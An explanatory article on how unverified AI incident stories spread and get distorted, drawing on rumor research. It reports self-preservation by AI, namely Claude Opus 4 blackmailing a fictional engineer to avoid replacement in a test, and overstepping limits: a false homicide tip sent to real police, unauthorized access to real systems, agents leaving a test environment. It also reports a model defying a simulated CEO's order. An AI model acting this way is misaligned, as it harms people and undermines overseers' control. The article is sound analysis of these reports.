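# How unverified AI incident stories spread and shape beliefs about AI risk

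## What an unverified AI incident story is

An unverified AI incident story is a report that an AI system contributed to harm, or nearly did, which nobody has yet checked against good evidence. These stories reach the public as social media posts, screenshots of chatbot conversations, headlines and company announcements. Some turn out to be accurate, others get an important detail wrong or describe something that never happened, and many are never settled.

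Scholars have studied stories of this general kind for more than a century. In 1902 the psychologist William Stern ran the first experiments in which each person repeated an account to the next. Interest surged during the Second World War, when the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied the rumors circulating in the United States, which they feared would damage morale. The study of AI incidents is much younger. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reviewed the AI Incident Database, a public archive that then held just over 750 incidents. The database's editors work mainly from press reports, legal allegations and public disclosures, so, like ordinary readers, they often lack decisive facts that someone else holds.

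### The terms

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database also includes near harm. For example, it counts a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own fault and shuts itself down, because the built-in safeguard worked.

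Both definitions leave open how large a part the AI must have played. Atherton and McGregor (2026) use the word "implicated" in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, though it need not be the main cause. The practical test is whether the same harm would probably have happened without it. An AI incident is therefore an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm. Behavior that researchers provoke in an experiment is a test result rather than an incident, however alarming it may be.

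*Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) gives the standard definition of rumor as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". "Instrumentally relevant" means that the people who pass the statement on think it useful. Rumors arise when a situation is unclear or threatening, and people use them to make sense of it and manage the danger. This separates rumor from gossip, which is talk that judges individuals, and from urban legends, which are entertaining tales, usually with a moral. Someone who forwards a story about a coding assistant that deleted a company's files may enjoy telling it, but the message is mostly a warning to colleagues who use the same assistant.

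A primary source is the record closest to the event, such as a log, a company's postmortem, a court filing, or the victim's own account. Such a record is not always candid. Atherton and McGregor observe that a primary document can be authoritative about what an institution said or did and still protect that institution from responsibility.

An AI incident story is "unverified" when nobody has yet checked its claim against a primary source or independent evidence. Such a story may still be true. DiFonzo and Bordia note that a true statement can rest on either secure or insecure evidence, whereas a false statement can rest only on insecure evidence. In the week after the bombing of Hiroshima, for example, one rumor held that the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine mist of gasoline. Another, which was correct, held that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles.

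A rumor is still unverified when an official repeats it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news organizations reported killings and anarchy in New Orleans as true on the word of the mayor and the police chief, whose statements later proved unsubstantiated.

An unverified claim may turn out to be true. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) examines 330 Twitter conversations about rumors from nine events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. Journalists on the team judged how each rumor ended. Of the conversations, 159 concerned rumors that proved true, 68 concerned rumors that proved false, and 103 concerned rumors that stayed unresolved. True rumors therefore made up 70% of the conversations about resolved rumors. That figure shouldn't be applied to AI stories, because the team sampled heavily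 shared posts, several conversations often concerned the same rumor, and none of the events involved AI.

In the same data, the median true rumor took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one took more than fourteen. This is probably because one good witness can confirm an event, while showing that it did not happen means checking everywhere it might have. Users tended to support unresolved rumors whether they were true or false, so the number of people who endorsed a claim was a poor guide to whether it was true.

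### Five ways a story can depart from the facts

A story about an AI incident can go wrong in at least five ways.

- Somebody invented the event. A post describes a chatbot that emptied a customer's bank account, and there was no such customer (a hypothetical case).
- A test or thought experiment is told as real use. In 2023 a story spread about a US Air Force drone that killed its operator, and the officer who had told it later called it a thought experiment.
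- People wrongly blame AI for a real event. Failing legacy equipment grounded flights across the United States in November 2026, and some people suspected runaway AI.
- A real AI event grows in the telling. An AI agent with remote access to a user's computer did once make changes that left the machine unusable, as Ezell and colleagues recount; a version in which the agent attacked its owner would be an exaggeration.
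- People dismiss a true event as a hoax. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, in an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and a reader who waves that away as marketing has rejected a true report.

These errors can concern whether the event happened, its setting, its cause, or its scale. A story can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so asking whether it is true is often too blunt. What a listener should conclude also depends on which part is wrong. The model's behavior may still be worrying if the event was really an experiment, but there is no behavior to explain if the event was invented.

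Dismissal deserves the same care as the other four, because sensible skepticism can lead to it. Someone who catches an exaggeration is tempted to reject the whole story, including the smaller event that was exaggerated. In *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird (2023) warn that when authorities label a claim misinformation and it later turns out to be valid, or possibly valid, they lose credibility they will need the next time. The two researchers favor the word "rumor" partly because it doesn't commit the speaker to calling the claim true or false.

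### Why AI incidents breed rumor

Many kinds of event produce rumors. AI incidents do so with unusual ease, for reasons that have to do with who can see what.

Checking an AI incident story starts with the logs, the time-stamped records of what a system received and did. When an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser) causes harm, the cause is rarely a single bad output. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes such an incident as a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory reads and exchanges with other software. A screenshot shows an outsider only one moment in that sequence. Incident databases don't show much more. Ezell and colleagues point out that they depend on voluntary, public information, which usually leaves out the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model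 produces before it acts.

Sometimes even the company lacks the record. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not require entries for tool calls or memory writes, and that an attack planted gradually may be discovered after the six months have passed. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the person reporting from facts that are unattainable for anyone, because a system did not monitor itself well enough or somebody destroyed the data. They count causation among the hard cases. Logs do not record what would have happened without the AI, which has to be known to say that the AI caused a harm.

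Incident stories are also hard to check because a language model typically picks each word partly at random, weighted by probability, so the same request can produce different behavior. If a model does something harmful once in 200 runs, a skeptic who repeats the request ten times will see nothing wrong about 95% of the time (0.995^10 ≈ 0.951). The skeptic may then announce in good faith that the story is fake, even though the person who saw it happen is equally sincere. Incidents involving agents are even harder to check, because agents assemble tools and data as they go, and the combination that led to the harm may never have existed during testing.

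The company knows the most about an incident, but it may want to play it down to protect its reputation or because of possible lawsuits and regulators. Occasionally, it may want its product to look formidable. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone could see the replies, but the explanation came from Grok's developer, xAI, which attributed them in a statement to a change in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

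Gaps in a company's account are not always concealment, because the company may not know the cause itself. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Lawyers usually advise silence, but that does not help. In an experiment described in DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors*, people who heard negative rumors about a food manufacturer were as uncertain and suspicious after a "no comment" from the company as after the rumor alone.

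### Importance times ambiguity

In 1947 Allport and Postman condensed the conditions for rumor into a formula, which they called the basic law of rumor:

R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Because i and a are multiplied, rumor falls to zero when either is zero. If they were added, an important event would generate rumor even when everybody knew exactly what had happened.

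The outages of November 2026 show how this works. Over several days, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is 'fine'* (2026) described the grounding of flights on November 13 as the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. If each factor is scored from 0 to 10, with numbers chosen for illustration, importance might be 9, since people were stuck in airports or could not use their bank, and ambiguity might be 8, since nobody had explained why so much was breaking at once. The product is 72. A brief fault in a chatbot that no one relied on might be just as ambiguous, but with an importance of 1 its product would be 8.

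New information should then lower the product. Edwards (2026), in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, attributed the grounding to instability in the aviation agency's legacy equipment. That reduces the ambiguity about the flights to perhaps 2 and the product to 18, with the flights as important as before. The cause of the cluster as a whole remained unclear. The White House ruled out evidence of a cyberattack but did not supply another cause, and senators from both parties asked for a fuller explanation. Without one, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a technology expert had suggested AI could be responsible. By November 19, Kitson reported in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), officials were having to counter speculation that ranged from malicious actors to unchecked AI.

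Kitson's headline does give AI a secondary role after all, through the fixes, and part of Mullin's remark was about AI-written repairs rippling through older systems. The formula can't help judge that point, because it estimates only how much people will talk, and a high score is not evidence that the talk is wrong.

Allport and Postman adapted their law of rumor from earlier work on how people make predictions, and did not measure rumors to establish it. In the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani wrote that the law picks out the right variables but that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship. Importance has caused more difficulty than ambiguity. It is hard to measure, and Zubiaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people passed on the least important rumors more. In an early amendment, the researcher Chorus added the public's critical thinking,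 which should reduce rumor.

The psychologist Ralph Rosnow made the larger revision by giving emotion, which Allport and Postman had left out, a central role. He argued that people spread rumors to cope with anxiety and uncertainty. They prefer rumors they find credible, but strong anxiety makes them less careful about plausibility. *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission* (Walker and Beckerle, 1987) tested the role of anxiety on 24 students waiting to retake an examination orally. Half watched a classmate fail, and the other half went over easy sample questions. The first group, who were more anxious, repeated rumors more eagerly. The experiment was very small, but its result fits the theory.

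Fieldwork has given Rosnow's account less support. *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2006) examined rumors after a student's sudden death from meningitis and during the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. In both settings, belief in a rumor strongly predicted whether people passed it on, while the anxiety it caused typically had no overall effect. Belief also mattered most for the rumors that frightened people most, roughly the opposite of what one would expect from Rosnow's account. *Community Intelligence and Social Media Services* (Oh, Agrawal and Rao, 2013) ranked the causes of rumor on Twitter during social crises, with the lack of a clear source first, personal involvement second and anxiety third. That ordering fits the 1947 formula, since a missing source is a form of ambiguity and personal involvement is close to importance.

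DiFonzo's own list has four factors: uncertainty, anxiety, importance and belief. He and Bordia also changed the theory to treat a rumor as a working hypothesis that a group discusses. In their account, people take part to find out the facts, to get on with one another, or to feel better about themselves and their own side. Rumors tend to grow more accurate as they travel among people who are intent on facts, and less so when they serve the other two purposes.

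The chance to check a rumor also affects its accuracy. In a wartime study of American soldiers in the South Pacific, men could ask their officers whether a story was false, and the rumors that survived were highly accurate. Someone who reads that an AI agent has wiped a stranger's hard drive has no comparable source to ask.

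## How tests and thought experiments come to be told as real events

Researchers often study AI systems by putting them in invented situations. They may tell a model that it works for a fictional company, or give it a goal and an obstacle and watch what it does. Military planners do this less formally when they imagine how a weapon might fail. An accurate account of either includes a qualifier such as "in a simulation" or "hypothetically", and without it the account is usually false. Experiments on retelling show that people often lose details this small, so the qualifier can disappear without anyone lying.

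### What retelling does to a story

Psychologists call experiments like William Stern's, in which a story passes from person to person, transmission chains. In the best-known early chains, which Frederic Bartlett described in *Remembering* (1932), British participants passed on a Native American story and gradually altered it to fit their own culture. Researchers have since named the changes that tellers make, which are dropping details (leveling), emphasizing the few that remain (sharpening), and changing the story to fit what they already expect (assimilation).

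Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used the method to study how people pass on news of a danger, in this case triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is in dispute. Only one of their 152 participants had heard of it. They ran 15 chains of 7 to 12 people and analyzed the first ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it with the second person for as long as the two liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations, broke them into 61 distinct pieces of information, and traced each piece from one person to the next. They also counted the sentences that called triclosan harmful and those that called it safe.

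In one chain, presented as typical, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants added seven new pieces along the way, and two of those lasted, so the final conversation held five. The chains also became less alike, with about 53% of what one chain discussed missing from another at the start and 87% by the tenth person. One chain ended up focused on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

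The heaviest losses came at the first two positions. After that, each piece of information had roughly a 20% chance of being lost at each retelling, whatever its type. If the phrase "in a simulation" is lost at the same rate, its chance of surviving five of these later retellings is 0.8^5, or about 33%. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not track qualifiers separately. Qualifiers may well be lost more often than average, since the story still makes sense without them.

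The sense of danger lasted better than the facts. According to the curves the researchers fitted, by the tenth person the number of reassuring statements had fallen to about 11% of its starting level, and the number of alarming ones to about 24%. Participants who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts and keep the alarming ones. Their listeners then shifted toward the tone of what they had heard. Moussaïd and colleagues modeled the shift like this:

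new rating = old rating + 0.45 × (tone − old rating)

The rating is how dangerous the listener thinks the chemical is, and the tone is the share of negative statements among those that took a side. Both run from 0 to 1. A listener who starts with a rating of 0.60 and hears a conversation with a tone of 0.90 ends with a rating of 0.735. The higher rating then influences what they say to the next person.

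The process can also make a story more reassuring. Some participants played down the harmful side, and in the researchers' computer simulations, a group of like-minded people pulled a message toward their initial view, even when the message originally supported the opposite one. Worried people may therefore retell a story about an AI system that misbehaved in a test without mentioning the test, while people who are not worried may leave out the misbehavior and say it was only a test.

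The experiment covered one chemical and face-to-face conversation. Online, a screenshot may carry a post's original wording to thousands of readers. A story gets distorted when someone rewrites it as a headline, caption or video script. It can reach millions of people after only two or three rewrites, so each one matters more than a retelling in conversation.

### The drone that killed its operator

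In 2023, a story about a military drone killing its operator went through several such rewrites within days. The main versions survive and show what changed and when.

On May 23 and 24 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British aviation body, held a conference in London on the future of air combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone whose task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, a human operator had the final say on each strike, but the drone earned points for destroying missiles, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. Its trainers then taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, and it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to control it. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn*, Hamilton wanted to persuade the audience that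 nobody can discuss AI without discussing ethics.

Hamilton was reported as saying "We were training it in simulation", but by his own later account no one had trained anything, even in simulation. The version that everyone else retold therefore lacked the most important qualifier, that the story was hypothetical.

The society then published highlights of the conference. Its writer stayed close to Hamilton's account, quoted him at length, and twice made clear that the attack took place in a simulation, but made small additions. The writer explained that the operator's refusals were "interfering with its higher mission", which makes the drone's scoring rule sound like a belief. The heading asked whether Skynet was here already. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* explains that Skynet is the AI system that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. The heading therefore gave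 readers a plot to fit the passage into.

By June 1 people outside the conference were sharing the passage. Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted it word for word on his blog, while others rewrote it. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that told the whole story in five short sentences. Its author wrote that the Air Force had trained an AI drone to destroy missile sites and that "The AI then started attacking the human operators". The text didn't mention the simulation, although the attached screenshot did. It also left out the points and changed one operator to several.

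An Instagram video posted on June 2 kept the details about the simulation and the points, but the speaker, whom the post identified as the YouTuber Philip DeFranco, added that one drone "had a mind of its own". A post on the blog Geek Native included the line "Has it… has it started?" The War Zone's editors later changed the title of the military news article *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, but its web address still includes the words "went full terminator".

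Leaving the points out of Hamilton's story matters almost as much as leaving out the simulation. The kind of drone he described would learn by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some outcomes and penalizing others. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that such systems do surprise their designers, but usually by taking directions literally or finding loopholes in the scoring. He mentioned a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell so that it could never lose. Hamilton's drone is a similar example of careless scoring, but retellings that omit the points turn it into a story about a machine that rebelled.

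On June 2 the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and described the simulation as a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation and said others had taken Hamilton's comments out of context. Three days later the fact-checking organization PolitiFact rated the story false in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023).

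These denials differ slightly, since Hamilton blamed his own wording and the spokesperson blamed the way others had used it. The War Zone's reporter also pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. Full Fact could not establish which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, or who had devised the thought experiment. The only evidence for the event was Hamilton's account, which he withdrew, so there is good reason to stop believing the story. But the stronger claim that no such simulation ever took place depends on the word of Hamilton and his employer.

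The story kept circulating partly because Hamilton added in his correction that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realize that this was "a plausible outcome". Later in 2023, Stratton and Kehrt retold the episode in The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military. They narrated the killing in two paragraphs, described the online reaction in the third, and reported the denial in the fourth, followed immediately by Hamilton's remark that the outcome was plausible. Every sentence accurately reports what people said, but someone who stops reading after the second paragraph will believe in a simulation that never happened.

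Other versions kept the error alongside the correction. Willison added an update below the quotation. A writer at Daily Kos placed the society's notice above the original passage but left the headline as *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*. The headline presents the killing as fact and also changes the roles, making the drone the operator and the operator its commanding officer.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the retraction made no difference to people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, who simply concluded that the event could have happened. Shanahan thought it could not have, at least not as described. Scharre considered it a good thought experiment, because systems do behave in surprising ways. Shanahan and Scharre disagree about how capable and how well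 controlled military AI is. Hamilton's anecdote is not evidence either way, and the retraction settled only whether the event took place, not whether it could.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Unlike the drone story, the widely repeated story that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer who planned to replace it came from a test.

In 2025, a model that Anthropic was testing for safety before release resorted to blackmail. The Jerusalem Post described such a test as involving a simulated company, a fictional executive and a threat of shutdown. Anthropic classifies the behavior as "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful choices by AI agents, and has also tested models in scenarios involving corporate espionage and murder. In a later study of the same problem, Anthropic explained that its researchers devise situations in which an agent's failure would plausibly do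 harm, write them up as simulated deployments, and run models through them. The threats in the blackmail test were therefore real model output directed at fictional people.

Popular versions repeat the threats but are less careful to say that the people threatened were fictional. *whistle blowing models*, a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly, calls the episode an experiment but says Claude threatened "a user who was planning to turn it off", which suggests a real customer. The headline of BlockPort's *Anthropic* includes "Claude stopped blackmailing engineers after retraining", as though the model had been blackmailing real people for some time. An article on the website Parameter says Opus 4 used blackmail "against its own engineering team", then correctly explains that the evaluation was a corporate simulation and that no engineer faced a genuine threat. But many readers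 never get beyond the headline or the opening, and a person who repeats the story is likely to repeat its most striking sentence.

Reporters can write about such tests without presenting them as real events. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on another Anthropic experiment, in which researchers invented a plan to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm and kept going after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it to stop. The reporters wrote that Claude had overruled "a fictional CEO", and warned near the top of the article that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about companies' incentives and about what the findings prove.

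That summary is accurate only because it includes the word "fictional". A reader who repeats it without that word is claiming that Claude defied the real head of Anthropic and helped an employee blow the whistle on the company. The safest way to write about a simulation is probably to make it part of the action, as in "researchers invented an executive and Claude threatened him", because a reteller would have to rebuild the sentence to leave the simulation out. Moussaïd and colleagues did not test wording of this kind, so this is an inference from their finding that separate pieces of information get lost.

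The result is still informative even though the company was imaginary. Other researchers have reproduced the blackmail in Claude and in other companies' models, so it was not an accident of a single run. The tests show that some models would make the threat in a specially arranged situation. They give little idea of how often that situation arises in ordinary use, or whether a model would behave the same way in a messier one. The lead researcher argued in the Bureau's story that the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability, which an artificial scenario can do.

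Anthropic attributes the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If Anthropic is right, alarming stories about AI can affect models as well as readers. But the company is explaining its own product's behavior, and the explanation is much harder to establish than the behavior.

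Anthropic also reports, according to The Jerusalem Post, that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmail people in tests and score perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluations. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the model that later wrote to the Philadelphia police.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An O'Reilly commentator noted that Claude models sometimes tried to contact the police when asked to do something that might be illegal. As far as the commentator could tell, this had happened only in research and never "in the wild". That distinction was reasonable at the time. In a typical test, the email account and the police department are both simulated.

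On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated test at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model had to visit randomly selected web pages, invent tasks that someone might perform there, and perform them. Anthropic had instructed it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

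One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. It was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the Philadelphia Police Department uses to gather information about real killings. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" on the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

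The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. They then found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic took 72 days, until September 28, to notice what its model had done. The police say Anthropic notified them on October 7, while a note in the company's report gives October 8. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

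This is much better evidence than anyone had for the drone story. Anthropic had a record of what the model did, and the police, who had different interests, had a dated submission in their files. Neither had much reason to invent the incident, and disclosing it embarrassed Anthropic.

Even so, details went missing within a day. On October 9, Anthropic identified the model and published the text of the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). On October 10, Mitchell wrote in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) that nobody knew which model was involved or what the tip claimed, although anyone could read both on Anthropic's website. The story had reached Mitchell through a small transmission chain of news outlets, from a local television station by way of The Verge, with additions from Engadget and TechCrunch.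 Four days later, the caption in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) attributed the police statement to Chicago, although the headline above it had the right city.

The Straits Times' headline *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) leaves out that this happened during a company's test. The omission is fairly harmless because the headline is still true: the tip went to a real police department about a real homicide. Leaving the test out of the blackmail story would make it false, because everyone in that story was fictional. By the definitions used for AI incidents, the tip is at least a case of near harm, even though it came from a test.

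The test does matter for judging the model's motive. Anthropic's view is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", and the tip's empty contact fields and stock phrasing fit that reading. This is again a company's interpretation of its own model, and Anthropic added that its view might change with further analysis. Readers who hear only that an AI sent the police a fake murder tip may think it meant to mislead detectives or frame somebody. The tip also isn't proof that Claude now reports people to the police in earnest. In the earlier research, a model contacted the authorities because a user seemed to be breaking the law, whereas in Philadelphia there was no suspect and the model was filling in a form.

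The police tip was one of several tests in 2026 that reached outsiders. In the Hugging Face incident that July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Their own records of these events would contain the words "in a simulation", so a skeptic could quote them accurately and still wrongly conclude that the events weren't real.

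To interpret a test, then, a reader needs to know what the system was connected to and who was on the other end. Hamilton's drone was connected to nothing and no one. The blackmail test used invented emails and people, while the police tip went through a live website to a real department. Companies do not always volunteer this information, and Anthropic itself was mistaken about it for months in the cybersecurity evaluations. By the time it disclosed the police tip in October, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

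## Invented incidents and events wrongly blamed on AI

The blackmail test and the police tip both began with something a model really wrote. In some other AI incident stories, a person made up the evidence, or people blamed a real accident on an AI system that had no part in it.

Faking evidence of an AI incident takes little skill. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser and take a screenshot of an answer that a chatbot never gave. People can pose as bots on websites meant for them, or use a video generator to make footage of a robot that nobody built. They can also tell a real system to write something alarming, then share the output without the instruction. These staged demonstrations are the hardest to expose, because the output is genuine and only the missing instruction would show why the system produced it.

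### Fake search answers among real ones

On May 14, 2024, Google made AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, available at the top of search results for everyone in the United States. Social media soon filled with screenshots of absurd or dangerous answers. In one, the model recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza, and in another it advised people to eat rocks. Others appeared to show harmful advice about depression, smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars.

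In a blog post on May 30, Google (2024) identified which screenshots were real. It said the answers about depression, smoking in pregnancy and dogs in cars "never appeared", and that a very large number of other screenshots were also fake. The answers about rocks and glue were real. Hardly anyone had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and there was almost nothing serious on the web about the question. The system summarized a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its site. The glue answer came from a discussion forum.

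Journalists ran the searches themselves and confirmed that some of the answers were real. Lifehacker's staff got the advice about glue, including a recommended brand, but judged that people had clearly doctored some other screenshots as a joke. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that Google's AI search had advised eating one to three rocks a day.

The fakes were harder to check because only Google knew what its system had shown to every user, and it published no records. Google advised anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot to repeat the search, but that test works best on the first day. Google had spent the preceding holiday weekend removing bad answers, according to Lifehacker, and Google's blog post listed changes that stopped summaries from appearing for many queries. By then, one would expect a repeated search to find nothing whether the screenshot was genuine or fake.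 Google also had an obvious interest in calling embarrassing answers fake, but it admitted that the two most famous ones were real, which makes its denial of the others easier to believe.

Reporters then misread Google's statement in opposite ways. Quartz listed a suggestion that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge among several viral answers and shortly afterward quoted Google's denial that it had given dangerous results about depression, so readers could still come away believing the false story. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* reported that Google considered most of the shared screenshots fake. Google had given no proportion, and the claim gave readers a reason to dismiss true stories.

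Platformer's writer thought the fakes hardly mattered, since a search engine that recommends eating rocks makes nearly any screenshot plausible. That explains why people believed the fakes, but it doesn't make them harmless. Advice to eat rocks is easy to dismiss, whereas encouraging a suicidal person to jump would be a much more serious failure and would call for a different response.

### People posing as bots on Moltbook

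Moltbook is a social network, famous since early 2026, where AI agents post and comment and humans are only supposed to watch. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, shared screenshots of a post whose author wanted private spaces where humans could not read what the bots told each other. He called what was happening "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen. If the post was real, AI agents were trying to escape human observation.

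MIT Technology Review found that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post, Business Today (2026) reported. According to Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It*, Moltbook had leaked the tokens that agents used to log in, so outsiders could easily post under an agent's name. Complex also relayed Peter Girnus's claim that he had written the viral manifesto in 20 minutes. That claim is unverified, and he might have wanted credit for a famous hoax.

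Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, investigated several viral posts and concluded that humans seemed to have written or at least directed them. A researcher quoted in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* called the extent of human scripting "close to impossible to measure", because posts arrive through a software interface that doesn't show what produced them.

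*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to measure it anyway, using the times of accounts' posts. An agent acting on its own wakes on a schedule, called a heartbeat, so it should post at regular intervals, while a person posts in bursts. The study used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 29, 30 and 31 minutes give about 0.03. Gaps of 2, 3 and 475 minutes, which might be three quick posts, a night's sleep and a fourth post, give about 1.4.

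A shutdown of Moltbook let the researchers test their method. The site reset its login tokens, so an unattended agent would stay silent until its owner noticed. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were running the irregular accounts. The researchers then traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the site's design, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

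Irregular timing does not always mean that a person is posting, however. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active persistent accounts and found that 99 posted irregularly, but typically with less than four minutes between actions and often less than one. It concluded that these accounts were automated, since nobody types at that pace for long. A bot that responds whenever others post would look as irregular as a human. The finding about the four viral phenomena is therefore only suggestive. The evidence is stronger for the post that Karpathy shared, because reporters identified a human author.

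There is a large middle ground between posts written by humans and posts that AI agents produce independently. A person has to create each agent's account and tell the agent how to behave. In *On Moltbook* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted an expert interviewed by MIT Technology Review, who said that nothing on the site happens without explicit human direction. That claim is too strong if it means that a person chose the content of every post. Stewart was more careful, telling Fortune (2026) that some posts came from humans, some from AI, and some from AI that a human had steered toward a topic. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) is also cautious, treating its results as patterns on the site, not as clean evidence about independent agents.

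Some people stood to make money from the illusion. Santiago Cortes wrote in an opinion piece for ArtReview that the most dramatic screenshots led back to people with AI businesses to promote. The Daily Dot reported that at least 19% of the site's bots seemed to be launching crypto coins, whose value depends on attention. Still, the illusion is not a reason to dismiss autonomous agents altogether. Stewart told Fortune that agents able to carry out tasks on their own are "not science fiction", and the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support that.

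### The runaway medical robots

In September 2026, videos spread of a white humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown running through city streets with police behind it. One caption on X read, "This isn't staged. This isn't a demo." According to a caption on TikTok, the robot had escaped from a hospital and been captured in an alley. Some of the videos imitated live television news, with text overlays and helicopter views.

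The fact-checking site Lead Stories collected examples from X, TikTok, Facebook and YouTube for *Prebunk* (2026) and pointed out glitches typical of AI-generated video. A road marking read ARECN, with the R upside down, and a corner shop was named "Policeice". The robot vaulted over obstacles with extreme athleticism, which suggested to Lead Stories that the makers had used video-to-video AI. This technique takes real footage, for instance of a parkour athlete, and generates a video of a different figure making the same movements. Lead Stories concluded that many of the videos were AI-generated and showed no real people or situations.

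Garbled lettering is strong evidence that a video is AI-generated, but its absence proves little, because generators keep improving. The captions that Lead Stories quoted offer a more reliable clue, because they name no city, hospital or date for the escape. A police chase through a crowded center would leave witnesses, emergency calls and a hospital missing a robot, and a reporter could look for any of these without analyzing the video.

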